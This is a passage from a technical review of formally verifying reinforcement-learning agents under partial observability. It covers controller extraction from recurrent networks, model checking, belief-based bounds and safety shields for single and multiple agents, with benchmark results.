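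The number of pairs is at most the number of model states times the number of memory settings. Let x(s, n) be the probability that a run starting from the pair (s, n) ever enters a bad state. This is 1 if s is bad and 0 if no path from the pair leads to a bad state. For every other pair,

x(s, n) = Σ P(s, n → s′, n′) x(s′, n′)

where the sum runs over all possible next pairs. This gives one linear equation per unknown. A program must find the pairs with probability 0 before solving the equations, because loops can otherwise make the answer ambiguous. For an agent that listens forever, the equation would be x = x, which any number satisfies, although the correct answer is 0.

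### The two-door calculation

Suppose that in version A the controller opens a door as soon as one side leads by two readings. Its memory holds the current lead. By symmetry, it is enough to consider a tiger on the left. Let xₖ be the probability that the agent is eaten when the left side leads by k readings. With a lead of 2, the agent opens the right door and is safe, so x₂ = 0. With a lead of −2, it opens the left door, so x₋₂ = 1. The remaining equations are

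x₁ = 0.15 x₀

x₀ = 0.85 x₁ + 0.15 x₋₁

x₋₁ = 0.85 x₀ + 0.15

Substituting the first and third equations into the second, and writing e for x₀, gives

e = 0.15² + 2(0.85)(0.15)e

The first term is the probability of two wrong readings in a row. The second covers one right and one wrong reading, in either order, which brings the lead back to zero. The solution is e = 0.0225 / 0.745, or about 3.0%. A controller that waits for a lead of three has five unknowns instead of three, and the same method gives about 0.55%.

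The chain also shows how much longer the agent must wait for the extra safety. Adding one to the right-hand side of the equations for every reading gives the average waiting time, which is about 2.7 readings for a lead of two and 4.2 for a lead of three. The solution also gives the risk at each intermediate point. After one misleading reading, for example, the risk of being eaten is 17.6%, though the agent cannot know that the reading was misleading.

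Realistic models need far larger chains, but programs called probabilistic model checkers can often handle them. Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2021), in *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, note that these methods scale to Markov chains with billions of states. Model checkers can also check more complicated requirements, such as alternating between two places forever without a collision. The program translates the requirement into an automaton that tracks progress and combines it with the model, so the task is again to compute the probability of reaching certain states.

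### Finding a controller to check

The calculation only shows how good a given controller is, so designers still need to find one worth checking. *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (2025) notes that this search is NP-complete for controllers that make no random choices and have a fixed memory size. The problem is in NP because a computer can check any proposed controller by solving the linear equations, but there may be far too many controllers to check them all. With three memory settings, 22 observations and four actions, there are 12⁶⁶ possible controllers, or more than 10⁷¹.

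The controller also needs enough memory. In an example from Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020), *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, a controller with one memory state that always moves up reaches the goal with probability 1/3. Adding a second memory state lets the agent alternate between up and down and reach the goal with probability at least 0.9. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026) shows that finite-state controllers are sufficient for requirements that set a safety threshold, although finding one can still be difficult.

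A popular alternative to searching through controllers is to train a recurrent neural network, which reads observations one at a time and summarizes the past in a vector of numbers called its hidden state. Training needs only simulated runs, so it can work in models that are too large for an exact search. But the hidden state is continuous, so the pairs of model states and memory settings no longer form a finite chain. Real computers store the numbers with limited precision, but there are still too many possible values to enumerate, since a vector of 64 numbers with 32 bits each has 2²⁰⁴⁸ of them.

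Designers can estimate how often a network fails by simulating it. Hudák and colleagues evaluate their networks with 512 simulations of typically up to 600 steps each. If none of the 512 simulations ended in failure, a designer could conclude with 95% confidence that the probability of failure within the simulated time was below about 0.6%. Establishing a bound of one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million simulations without a failure. Solving the equations for a finite-state controller can establish such a bound without sampling, for runs of any length.

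### Verifying a network directly

A recurrent network can itself be analyzed, but only under narrow conditions. The usual approach fixes the number of steps and copies the network once for each step, which produces an ordinary network without memory. A solver then looks for a sequence of inputs that leads to a forbidden output. According to Carr and colleagues' 2021 article, existing methods of this kind take time exponential in the number of nodes. They also require rectified linear units, a simple type of unit, so they cannot handle the widely used LSTM networks that Carr and colleagues train.

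The limit on the number of steps is serious for an agent that may run for a long time, because a proof for 20 steps does not cover the twenty-first. The analysis must also include the environment, because whether an action is dangerous depends on the hidden state. A proof about the network's outputs alone does not establish the probability of disaster. Extracting a finite-state controller avoids both problems, but the proof then covers the controller rather than the original network.

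### Extracting a controller from a network

In *Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019), Carr, Jansen and colleagues trained a network and then restricted it to finite memory so that they could verify the resulting Markov chain. This version required a hand-designed memory structure for each application. The 2020 paper automated this step using a technique that Anurag Koul, Alan Fern and Sam Greydanus introduced in 2019.

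The technique inserts a small network that compresses the policy network's hidden state into a few numbers and rounds each one to −1, 0 or 1. With B numbers, there are at most 3ᴮ memory settings. The program then simulates the modified network and builds the controller's memory table by recording which setting follows which after each action and observation. The network's output layer supplies the action probabilities. A model checker combines the controller with the POMDP to form a Markov chain and computes whether the chain meets the requirement.

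If the controller fails the check, the failure probabilities for individual pairs show where it goes wrong. Carr and colleagues collect these critical pairs and measure how random the controller's choices are there. Nearly random choices suggest that the network was trained on too little relevant data, so the program generates new training runs that start from the critical states. If the choices are decisive but bad, the program adds memory to the controller. This loop is not guaranteed to find a safe controller, but each check is valid for the controller it examines.

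In the 2021 experiments, an agent had to cross a square grid without hitting fixed obstacles or a randomly moving one. On a grid four cells wide, with 1,088 states, the model checker PRISM found a success probability of 0.93 in about 17 minutes, while extraction found a controller with a success probability of 0.92 in under three minutes. On the next larger grid, PRISM ran out of its 12 GB of memory, while extraction reached 0.95 in about five minutes. On the largest model it solved, with 4.0 million states, extraction took about 17 hours and reached 0.97.

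These proofs establish how well the controllers perform, and some of the controllers would not be acceptable in practice. On a grid ten cells wide, the extracted controller fails 15% of the time. The proof does not show whether a better controller exists.

In the experiments, the proof took a small share of the total time when the model was small. On the five-cell grid, training took 206 seconds, extraction and related steps took 80 seconds, and verification took just over two. In larger models, building and checking the Markov chain took a growing share of the time and eventually pushed the method past its time limit of about 28 hours.

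The extracted controllers did worse in a benchmark where a rover must test rocks before deciding which to sample. Carr and colleagues had generated the training runs with a planner that assumes the full state is visible, which makes testing a rock pointless. They had to force the planner to check rocks occasionally, and even then the controller earned only 15.0 on one version, compared with 19.2 for a conventional solver. Verification measured this loss correctly, but it could not make the controller gather information when the network had never learned to do so.

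### What the proof covers

The proof covers the extracted controller, and Carr and colleagues warned in 2021 that its guarantees "do not directly carry over" to the network. The rounding can assign the same memory setting to two histories that the network treats differently. A single different action can then lead to observations that neither the controller nor the network encountered during extraction, and the two can behave very differently after that.

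A guarantee for the network would need a bound on this difference. Suppose that after every history, the network and the controller would choose different actions with probability at most 0.1%. Over a run of 30 steps, they would then behave identically with probability at least 97%, so the network's failure probability would exceed the controller's by at most three percentage points. But extraction relies on sampled runs, which do not establish how the network behaves after histories missing from the sample. Even if the bound held for every history, the difference in failure probability it allows would grow with the length of the run.

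The safer option is to deploy the controller and use the network only to find it. This can reduce performance slightly, but the proof then covers the policy that runs.

### Newer methods for finding verified controllers

Hudák and colleagues follow this approach in Lexpop, which trains a recurrent network by reinforcement learning, extracts a controller from it and verifies the controller with the model checker Storm. They tested two extraction methods. One builds a tree of sampled histories and merges branches after which the network behaves statistically alike. The other trains a second network whose memory can take only a chosen number of settings, with possibly random transitions between them. The second method lets designers set the size of the controller and so control how long verification takes.

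The experiments compared Lexpop with SAYNT, a solver that combines searching through controllers with exploring beliefs. SAYNT had 30 minutes, while Lexpop took about 23 minutes to train its network and two to eight to extract a controller. On a drone problem with 520,000 states, SAYNT found a controller with a success probability of 0.40. Lexpop's network reached 0.61 in simulations, and its extracted controller had a verified probability of 0.58 with only three memory settings. On a pursuit problem with 314,000 states, the verified results were 0.58 for SAYNT and 0.84 for Lexpop's controller with three memory settings. SAYNT did better on a smaller problem with 11,000 states, where it benefited from using the full model.

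The three-point loss on the drone problem is the difference between the network's simulated result and the controller's exact one. Reporting 0.61 as the verified success probability would be wrong, even though the proof and the simulations were both sound, because that figure comes from simulating the network.

With several candidate models, each produces its own Markov chain, and a controller's guarantee is the worst result among them. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (2025) repeatedly finds the model in which the current controller does worst and adjusts the controller to do better there. The robust version of Lexpop also looks for the worst model, but adds it to the models it trains the network on, then extracts a new controller.

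On a drone problem with 44,000 states and 3,200 possible models, the 2025 method reached an average worst-case success probability of 0.01, compared with 0.59 for Lexpop. The older method was slightly better on some small problems. It calculates how each change to the controller affects the entire state space, which takes a lot of computation in large models.

When Hudák and colleagues trained on randomly selected models instead of the worst ones, training became unstable and the verified worst-case results were much lower than the network's simulated performance. In some of the harder problems, a large gap between verified and simulated performance remained even when they trained on the worst models. They traced one such gap to the controller's limited memory, since a similar network with continuous memory matched the original. The final guarantee covers every model on the list, including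 those never used in training, but no model outside it.

### Bounding every possible policy

If an agent's policy is unknown, a safety proof has to cover the most dangerous policy. In *Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs*, Bork, Junges and colleagues (2020) check whether every policy based on observations keeps the probability of reaching a bad state below a threshold. They do not limit the agent's memory, because an adversary may have more memory than a designer expects. Their program calculates upper and lower bounds on the highest such probability, and these bounds are sometimes close enough to answer the question.

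The program treats each belief as a state of a new, fully observed model. There are usually infinitely many beliefs, so it selects a finite grid of them. If a belief falls between grid points, the program replaces it with a random choice among nearby points whose average is the original belief. This is like giving the agent extra information, which never lowers the best probability it can achieve, so the result is an upper bound on that probability.

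Suppose listening to the tiger gives no information, so the belief stays at 0.5 and the agent can open the safe door with probability at most 0.5. A grid that divides the beliefs into thirds has no point at 0.5, so the program replaces this belief with an equal chance of the beliefs 1/3 and 2/3. From either point, the agent can open the door more likely to be safe and succeed with probability 2/3, so the upper bound is 2/3. A grid of sixths includes 0.5, so the upper bound is exact.

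The number of grid points grows quickly as the grid gets finer. If ten states share an observation, a grid whose probabilities are multiples of 1/4 has 715 points, and one with multiples of 1/12 has 293,930. Bork and colleagues' program therefore starts with a coarse grid and refines it where the approximation is poor. It can also stop exploring at a belief and assume that the agent sees the full state from then on, which again can only raise the upper bound.

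Any particular policy gives a lower bound, since the best policy is at least as good. *Under-Approximating Expected Total Rewards in POMDPs* (Bork, Katoen and Quatmann, 2022) describes a method that explores beliefs up to some point and assumes that the agent follows a simple known policy afterward. The method can also remove a small part of a belief and count it at its worst possible value. For example, if an agent is 99.5% sure that the tiger is on the left, the program can treat this as certain and count the other 0.5% as failure. Most of the lower bounds were less than 10% off, including for models with tens of thousands of states. On one network problem with about 20,000 states, the method without this removal found a lower bound of 537 for the expected reward in 2.3 seconds, against an upper bound of 558. Removing parts of beliefs raised the time to 98.5 seconds without improving the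 result.

The table shows results from the 2020 paper, which compares Storm with a method that Gethin Norman, David Parker and Xueyi Zou built for PRISM in 2017. Each number is a maximum probability of reaching the target. PRISM used a coarse grid that divides probabilities into quarters.

| Benchmark | States | If the agent sees the state | PRISM's bounds | Storm's best bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
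| Grid with unreliable movement | 17 | 1 | 0.21 to 1.0 | 0.93 to 0.94 |
| Refueling | 470 | 0.99 | ran out of memory | 0.45 to 0.58 |
| Drone | 1,226 | 0.98 | ran out of time | 0.84 to 0.96 |
| Crypt | 1,972 | 1 | 0.33 to 0.79 | exactly 0.33 |

The smallest model has the widest PRISM interval, and Bork and colleagues conclude that the number of states is a poor guide to how hard verification will be. The Crypt benchmark has finitely many reachable beliefs, so Storm can examine all of them without a grid. The full-information bound is loose on this benchmark, at 1 when the true maximum is 0.33. On a larger version with about 70,000 states, Storm found the exact value of 0.2 in 8.5 seconds by examining every reachable belief, but its grid method, even with refinement, gave an upper bound of 0.94.

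If the target is a bad state and the permitted risk lies between the two bounds, the program has not shown whether every agent is safe enough, and running it longer may not help. No method can always bring the bounds together, because it would then approximate the maximum for every POMDP, which is impossible.

### What makes a proof invalid

Even a small change to a controller calls for a new proof. If the designers make the two-door agent faster by having it open a door after one reading, its failure probability rises from 3.0% to 15%. A network also needs a new proof after its weights are rounded to save memory or after it is retrained, even if retraining improves its average performance. Extracting and verifying a new controller is practical if the designers retrain occasionally and verification takes seconds, but not if the agent changes its policy after every action.

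A change in the world can invalidate the proof even if the agent stays the same. If the listening accuracy falls from 0.85 to 0.84, the controller that waits for a lead of two fails 3.5% of the time, which violates a guarantee of at most 3.1%. At an accuracy of 0.65, it fails 22.5% of the time. An upper bound over all policies still holds after retraining, because it covers the new policy too, but it still depends on the model of the world.

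## Computing a shield from the set of possible states

A shield, unlike a proof about one policy, covers every policy that uses only the actions it permits, so it remains valid while the agent learns. Designers build one by computing the winning region, which is the set of supports from which some policy can still succeed. A support is the set of states the agent could currently be in. The shield then blocks any action that could take the agent out of the winning region.

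### Why the probabilities do not matter

For a reach-avoid specification, whether an agent can succeed from a belief depends only on the belief's support. Suppose some policy succeeds with probability one from a belief b, meaning that it reaches the goal and never enters a bad state. Its overall probability of success is an average over the possible states, weighted by how likely each one is:

Pr(success from b) = Σₛ b(s) · Pr(success from s)

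A policy's probability of success under a belief is a weighted average over the states in the belief's support, so it can equal one only if the policy succeeds with probability one from every one of those states. The same policy therefore succeeds with probability one under any other belief with that support, whether two states are split 50 to 50 or 99 to 1. The argument fails for a threshold such as 0.99, because a policy can meet it while failing from some states if those states are unlikely enough.

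Every subset of a winning support is also winning, because the same policy works there. The union of two winning supports, though, may not be winning. In the two-door example, the agent can win from {tiger left} by opening the right door and from {tiger right} by opening the left door. In version A it cannot win from {tiger left, tiger right}, because it would need one policy that works for both.

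Designers can therefore replace the infinite set of beliefs with a finite graph of supports. An action leads from a support to one new support for each observation that could follow. The graph can still be enormous. Junges and colleagues tested a maze with 65 states in which the agent observes only whether it is in a trap or at the exit. Most cells look alike, so there are 2.9 × 10¹⁷ supports. A table with one byte for each would take 290 petabytes.

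An algorithm that uses this graph must also check that every state in the support has a path to the goal. Suppose an agent is waiting for an automatic gate to open, and the gate may be broken. A working gate opens with probability 0.5 at each step, and a broken one never opens. As long as the gate stays shut, the support is {working, broken}, and the graph has a transition in which the gate opens. An algorithm that gives this transition a fixed positive probability will compute that the gate eventually opens with probability one, which is wrong because "broken" has no path to the goal.

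### Two ways to find the winning region

One approach applies a standard model-checking algorithm to the graph of supports. The algorithm discards every support that contains a bad state, then every action that could lead to a discarded support. It also discards any support with no remaining path to the goal. These deletions can make other actions unsafe or cut off other paths, so the algorithm repeats the steps until nothing changes.

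Junges and colleagues implemented this approach in the model checker Storm. Their program represents each support as a string of bits, one for each state, and uses decision diagrams to store large sets of these strings compactly. This helps only if the sets are regular enough to compress. The program also gives each possible transition between supports an arbitrary positive probability, so it would give the wrong result for the broken gate.

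Their other algorithm searches for policies directly in the original model, without building the graph of supports. It starts with policies that have no memory and choose among actions using only the latest observation. A satisfiability solver, a program that looks for values that make a set of logical conditions true, searches for such a policy. Let A(o, a) mean that the policy may take action a after observation o, let C(s) mean that the agent may reach state s, and give each state a number R(s). For every state s that the agent may reach before the goal, the main conditions are:

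- s is not a bad state.
- If A(o, a) holds for the observation o in s, then C(s′) holds for every state s′ that a can lead to.
- At least one permitted action can lead to a state s′ with R(s′) < R(s).

The last condition ensures that a path to the goal exists, because the numbers decrease along the path, so the path cannot loop. The condition applies to every state the agent may reach, so the search handles the broken gate correctly. If the policy selects permitted actions at random, the agent has some chance of following such a path from any state it reaches, and over unlimited time it reaches the goal with probability one.

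A policy without memory fails in the earlier maze, where three cells look identical but going south leads to the goal from the middle cell and to a trap from the other two. The agent must go north from either outer cell, so without memory it also goes north from the middle cell and never reaches the goal.

The algorithm solves this by reusing policies it has already found. It first finds a policy that wins from the top corners of the maze, then adds that policy to the model as a shortcut. Taking the shortcut counts as reaching the goal in any state from which the known policy wins, and as entering a bad state anywhere else. The solver can then find a simple policy for the outer cells, which is to go north and take the shortcut. Each round can build on the previous ones, so the combined policies use more and more memory without the designers choosing an amount in advance.

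Every region the search finds is valid, so designers can stop early and still get a safe shield. But the search is incomplete, because it stops when it finds no more simple policies, and some winning supports may require a more complicated one. Adding memory settings to the policies makes the search complete, but m settings make the model m times larger, and some problems need exponentially many. Missing a winning support makes the shield stricter than necessary but never unsafe.

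The table shows results for some of the benchmarks, run on one core of a laptop with limits of 15 minutes and 6 GB of memory. The solver times are for searches that continued until they found no more policies.

| Benchmark | States | Supports | Winning supports found | Model checking | Solver search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks, 4 × 4 | 331 | 3.5 × 10⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁵ | 400 s | 19 s |
| Rocks, 6 × 6 | 816 | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | out of time | 753 s |
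| Refuel, 6 × 6 | 270 | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ | 1.2 × 10¹¹ | 219 s | 6 s |
| Avoid, 7 × 7 | 13,021 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | out of time | 745 s |
| Intercept, 7 × 7 | 4,705 | 6.4 × 10¹⁰ | 9.2 × 10⁴ | out of time | 116 s |
| Obstacle, 6 × 6 | 37 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 4.1 × 10⁷ | 6 s | 2 s |
| Obstacle, 8 × 8 | 65 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 3.8 × 10¹⁴ | out of memory | 30 s |

The solver search finished on all 12 instances, while model checking finished on only three. Junges and colleagues report that the search found the largest possible winning region in their benchmarks, although model checking could confirm this only where it finished. Neither the number of states nor the number of supports predicts well how difficult an instance is. The smaller Rocks problem has about 3,000 times fewer supports than the smaller Obstacle problem, but model checking took 400 seconds on the Rocks problem and six seconds on the Obstacle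 problem.

Stopping the search early saves time but produces a more restrictive shield. On the Avoid problem in the table, where a robot must keep its distance from patrols, the search took only 40 seconds to find a policy that wins from the start. The region it had found by then was about four million times smaller than the final one. A shield built from that region would be just as safe but would block many harmless actions.

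### What the shield permits

Let W be the winning region that the designers have computed. For a support B in W, the shield permits the actions

shield(B) = { a : every support that a can lead to from B is in W }

The shield can store W instead of a separate table of permitted actions. To check an action, it computes the supports the action could lead to and tests whether they are all in W. Any support contained in a winning support is also winning, so for each observation the shield only has to store the winning supports that are not contained in a larger one.

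Suppose the agent in the maze knows it is in one of the three identical cells but not which one. Going south could lead into a trap, so the shield permits only north. If the agent's history shows it is in the middle cell, the shield also permits south.

The definition also covers dangers several steps away. Suppose a rover must not run out of fuel, and one more step would take it too far from the nearest fuel station. The rover would not run out of fuel on that step, but the step leads to a support from which no policy can succeed. That support is outside W, so the shield blocks the step while the rover can still turn back.

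In version B of the two-door example, the winning region contains {tiger left, tiger right}, {tiger left}, {tiger right} and {safe}. The shield therefore permits only listening until the agent hears the tiger. It then also permits opening the safe door, and still permits listening because listening cannot take the agent out of the region. An agent that picks at random among the permitted actions needs four actions on average, two to locate the tiger and two more to open the safe door.

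In version A, the support never shrinks from {tiger left, tiger right}. This support is not winning for a reach-avoid specification, so no shield can guarantee success from the start. A shield for the avoid specification permits only listening. After ten sounds from the left and none from the right, the probability that the tiger is behind the right door is about three in 100 million, but the shield still blocks opening that door. To allow it, a shield would have to track probabilities and accept some risk.

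### Stalling, dead ends and fairness

A region for an avoid specification only needs to leave the agent at least one permitted action in every support. This keeps the agent safe, but the agent may never accomplish anything. In version B, an agent using such a shield can listen forever, even after it has learned where the tiger is.

The agent can also make success impossible without doing anything unsafe. Suppose a rover has to reach a destination, and the designers list only collisions as bad states. An avoid shield will prevent collisions, but it will still let the rover drain its battery and get stuck in an open field before it arrives.

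A reach-avoid shield prevents such dead ends because its winning region contains only supports from which the agent can still reach the goal with probability one. The shield does not prevent stalling, since it only blocks actions and cannot make the agent choose a useful one.

To guarantee progress, Junges and colleagues require the policy to be fair. If a run visits a support infinitely often, a fair policy takes every permitted action there infinitely often. A policy is fair if it always gives each permitted action at least some fixed positive probability. From any support in the winning region, permitted actions can lead to the goal, whichever possible state is the true one. Such a policy has some minimum chance of following a path to the goal each time, so over unlimited time it reaches the goal with probability one.

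Agents usually explore at random while they learn, which makes most of them fair during training. But if the designers turn off exploration afterwards, the final policy may keep repeating one permitted action and stall. Fairness also doesn't limit how long the agent takes. In version B, an agent that knows the tiger's side but still listens 99% of the time is fair, and it takes 100 actions on average to open the door.

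### Solving one room at a time

Even the solver search becomes too slow for large models. In *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023) divide the model into parts and compute a winning region for each. In their main example, a robot crosses a grid of four rooms, each three cells by three. Each move takes it one cell with probability 0.8 and two cells with probability 0.2.

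The model of a room contains its nine cells and any cells outside it that the robot could reach in one move. A run ends when the robot reaches one of these outside cells. The algorithm starts with the room that contains the goal and finds its winning region. It then moves to the neighboring rooms and treats any exit into that winning region as a goal. If a room's set of goals grows, the algorithm recomputes its winning region and rechecks the neighbors, until nothing changes.

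Sheng and colleagues prove that the combined regions form a winning region for the whole model. From any support in one room, the agent can safely reach an exit that is winning in the next room, and so on until it reaches the goal.

However, the combined region can be smaller than the one an algorithm would find for the whole model. In one example, the robot is in the fourth cell of the top row, just inside the right-hand room. The fifth cell is safe, but the sixth cell and the cell below the robot contain obstacles. Moving east is too dangerous because the robot might slip into the sixth cell. It can instead move west into the left-hand room and then east again, since a slip from the third cell would carry it into the fifth.

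The room-by-room algorithm misses this solution because neither room can be solved before the other. The fourth cell is winning only if the robot can win from the left-hand room, but going east from that room usually puts the robot back in the fourth cell. The algorithm therefore leaves the fourth cell out of the region, and the shield blocks actions that could lead there.

In return, the method works on much larger models. With a one-hour limit, computing a region for the whole model failed on a refueling problem with 1,081 states and on rock-collecting problems with about 37,000 and 1.2 million states. The divided version solved all three, but designers have to know the problem well enough to choose a useful division.

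The way Sheng and colleagues track the support has a separate weakness. Their planner represents the belief by a sample of possible states, called particles, so it may miss a state that is unlikely but possible. If a state has a probability of 1 in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 independent samples all miss it. The shield could then permit an action that is unsafe in that state. They acknowledge this risk and rely on a large enough sample. Tracking the exact support would remove the risk but require more computation.

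### Combining shields that work at the same time

Carr and colleagues (2025) also divide the model into parts, but designers can compute the shields for all the parts in parallel. Each part again includes the states that the agent could enter on leaving it. Each shield has to allow for all the states through which the agent could enter the part from a neighboring one. This may include situations that never occur in the full model, which makes the shield more cautious.

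At runtime, the agent may not know which part it is in. If its support includes states in several parts, each local shield receives the states in its own part and returns a set of permitted actions. The agent may take only actions that all of these shields permit:

shield(B) = shield₁(B₁) ∩ shield₂(B₂) ∩ … ∩ shieldₙ(Bₙ)

Here Bᵢ is the portion of the support in part i. Carr and colleagues prove that the combined shield never permits an action that leads to a bad state, but not that it always permits at least one action. For example, if one local shield permits only left and another permits only right, the agent has no permitted action.

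The two-door example shows why reaching a goal is harder to guarantee than avoiding a bad state. Suppose one part contains "tiger left" and the other "tiger right". Within each part the tiger's position is known, so both local problems are easy. The shield for "tiger left" permits listening and opening the right door, and the shield for "tiger right" permits listening and opening the left door. While both states remain possible, listening is the only action both shields permit.

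This is what the agent should do in version B. Once it hears the tiger, one of the two states drops out of the support, and the remaining shield lets it open the safe door. In version A, both states remain possible forever, so the agent can only keep listening. Each local shield guarantees success if its own part is correct, but combining the shields does not guarantee success. The proof by Carr and colleagues covers avoiding bad states. They also offer a procedure for reach-avoid specifications, but without a similar proof for the whole model.

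Their experiments used the same solver-based search for the full models and the parts, with a time limit of about 28 hours.

| Benchmark | States in full model | Time for one shield | Time with parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 6 × 6 | 37 | 1 s | 2 s |
| Obstacle, 16 × 16 | 257 | 6,314 s | 1,504 s |
| Obstacle, 20 × 20 | 401 | out of time | 1,605 s |
| Refuel, 16 × 16 | 4,609 | out of time | 860 s |
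| Evade, 8 × 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 213 s |
| Intercept, 16 × 16 | 49,235 | out of time | 4,601 s |

Carr and colleagues describe this as a two-orders-of-magnitude improvement in environment size, but the state counts they report show a smaller gain. The largest model for which they computed a single shield has 10,368 states. Of the models they solved in parts, the largest with a reported size has 49,235 states, about five times as many. They also solved one larger problem but do not report its full size.

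They chose the divisions by hand, usually splitting the grid into quadrants. For problems with a second moving agent, they used 16 parts, one for each combination of quadrants. They suggest that software could instead look for groups of states with few transitions between them, but leave this for future work.

### Several agents with different observations

Dividing a shield among several agents is harder because whether one agent's action is safe can depend on what the others do. If the agents cannot communicate, each needs a local shield that works from its own observations.

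Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024), in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*, begin with a central shield that sees the full state q and returns a set C(q) of safe joint actions. A joint action specifies what every agent does. The task is then to choose a set of actions Dᵢ(oᵢ) for each agent i and each observation oᵢ that it could receive. For every state that can occur, and all the observations the agents could receive there, the local sets must be nonempty and satisfy

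D₁(o₁) × D₂(o₂) × … × Dₖ(oₖ) ⊆ C(q)

This means that every combination of locally permitted actions is safe, so the agents can choose independently.

Suppose two robots can each press button 0 or button 1. In one state they must press the same button, and in another they must press different ones. Only the first robot can tell the states apart. If the shield restricts the first robot to button 0, the second would have to press 0 in one state and 1 in the other, which it cannot do. If the shield restricts the second robot to button 0 instead, the first can press the safe button in each state.

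A simple algorithm that picks a safe division for each state separately may make the wrong choice and fail. The number of combinations of divisions grows exponentially with the number of states, so trying them all is impractical. Melcer and colleagues use a satisfiability solver to choose the divisions for all states together. In their Flashlight problems, robots must keep moving and can see only adjacent squares unless they switch on a light. The solver found local shields for these problems, while the simple algorithm failed.

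Even a successful division of the central shield into local shields rules out some safe behavior. When the robots must press the same button, the central shield permits two joint actions, both pressing 0 or both pressing 1. Local shields can permit only one of these, because if each robot could choose either button, they might choose different ones.

Local shields may also need memory. *Shield Decentralization for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (2024), a shorter paper by the same researchers, adds memory by treating the last few states as a single larger state, so that each agent's observation includes what it saw recently. A robot that has just seen where the other one is can then move safely for a short time after its light goes out. But the number of these larger states grows quickly with history length. The general problem is undecidable,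 and no fixed history length is always sufficient. The algorithm always stops, but it may report failure even when a shield with more memory exists.

*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) instead uses assume-guarantee reasoning. Each agent's shield relies on guarantees about the other agents' behavior and provides guarantees in return. Designers can then compute the shields separately, but each agent's safety depends on the others keeping their guarantees.

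### Writing down a joint plan

In another approach, designers describe safe joint behavior themselves. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) introduces a small formal language for this. A specification lists the states the agents may enter next, which can depend on the current state, and it can repeat steps or add further ones. A program translates the specification into a central shield with memory and then into a local shield for each agent. Each local shield tracks every situation the central shield could be in, given what the agent has observed, and permits only actions that are safe in all of them.

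In one example, two robots on a small grid observe nothing. A shield that depends only on the latest observation would have to permit the same actions at every step, and no such shield can keep them safe. Yang and Yoshida specify a sequence of three joint moves that brings both robots to their targets without a collision, so each local shield only has to remember which step comes next. A shield failure occurs when a local shield can find no set of actions that it can guarantee to be safe. The model checker PRISM confirmed that the probabilities of a collision and of a shield failure are both zero, whatever policies the robots use.

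This works because the designers already knew a safe plan. Yang and Yoshida also tested two general specifications on random grids, with robots that chose randomly among the permitted actions. The conservative specification requires the next state to be safe in every situation that could arise. The permissive one distinguishes situations by what the robots observe, which leaves the robots more actions. The table gives results for 4 × 4 grids with nine obstacles.

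| Robots | How far each robot sees | Shield | Collision | Shield failure | All reach their targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | any distance | none | 72.7% | 0% | 27.3% |
| 2 | 2 cells | conservative | 0% | 0% | 5.1% |
| 2 | 2 cells | permissive | 0% | 0% | 92.9% |
| 2 | nothing | permissive | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 3 | 1 cell | conservative | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 1 cell | permissive | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |
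| 3 | 2 cells | permissive | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |

Both shields prevented every collision, but their usefulness depended heavily on what the robots could see. With three robots, increasing their view from one cell to two reduced the permissive shield's failure rate from 41.4% to 2.2%. When that shield fails, the system needs another way to choose the robots' actions. The conservative shield never failed in these tests, but this was often because it kept the robots where they were.

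## What shields did in experiments

In simulations, agents with a correctly computed shield never entered a bad state. In most of these experiments, this result was certain in advance because the researchers ran the agent in the same model they had used to compute the shield, and the proof covers every run in that model. The experiments are more useful for measuring how much computation a shield needs, how it affects learning, and how much reward an agent gives up to stay safe.

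### Learning in six grid worlds

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr and colleagues trained agents with and without shields in six small grid worlds. In Obstacle, an agent crosses a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it starts or how far each step will take it. In Refuel, a rover with noisy sensors must cross a grid without hitting an obstacle or running out of energy. In Avoid and Evade, the agent must reach a goal while staying clear of other robots, and in Intercept it must catch a robot before the robot leaves the grid. In Rocks, it must collect and deliver a valuable rock, but it cannot tell valuable rocks from dangerous ones until it samples them from an adjacent cell.

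The shields enforced reach-avoid specifications, and each took less than three minutes to compute.

| World | States | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 37 | 2 s |
| Refuel | 270 | 6 s |
| Rocks | 331 | 19 s |
| Evade | 4,232 | 142 s |
| Intercept | 4,705 | 116 s |
| Avoid | 5,976 | 167 s |

Carr and colleagues tested five deep reinforcement learning algorithms. REINFORCE, which learns from complete episodes, trained for 5,000 episodes, usually of at most 100 steps. The other four (DQN, double DQN, PPO and a version of soft actor-critic with memory) trained for 100,000 steps. The next table gives the number of episodes in which REINFORCE violated the specification, averaged over the six worlds.

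| Setting | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

An episode can contain at most one violation, so the unshielded agents failed in 63% of their training episodes. Even after training, they failed in about one episode in five, if the count after training also covers 5,000 episodes. This is partly because some of the worlds have little penalty for failure. In Refuel, a collision or an empty battery ends the episode but deducts no points, so an unshielded agent loses only its chance at the 10-point reward for arriving.

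### Why shielded agents often learned faster

In these worlds the agent earns little or nothing until it reaches the goal, and an untrained agent that acts at random rarely gets there. In Obstacle, a random policy crashes after about 12 steps on average. With a shield, it cannot crash and reaches the exit after about 47 steps. The shielded agent therefore receives the reward from its first episodes, while the unshielded agent mostly crashes.

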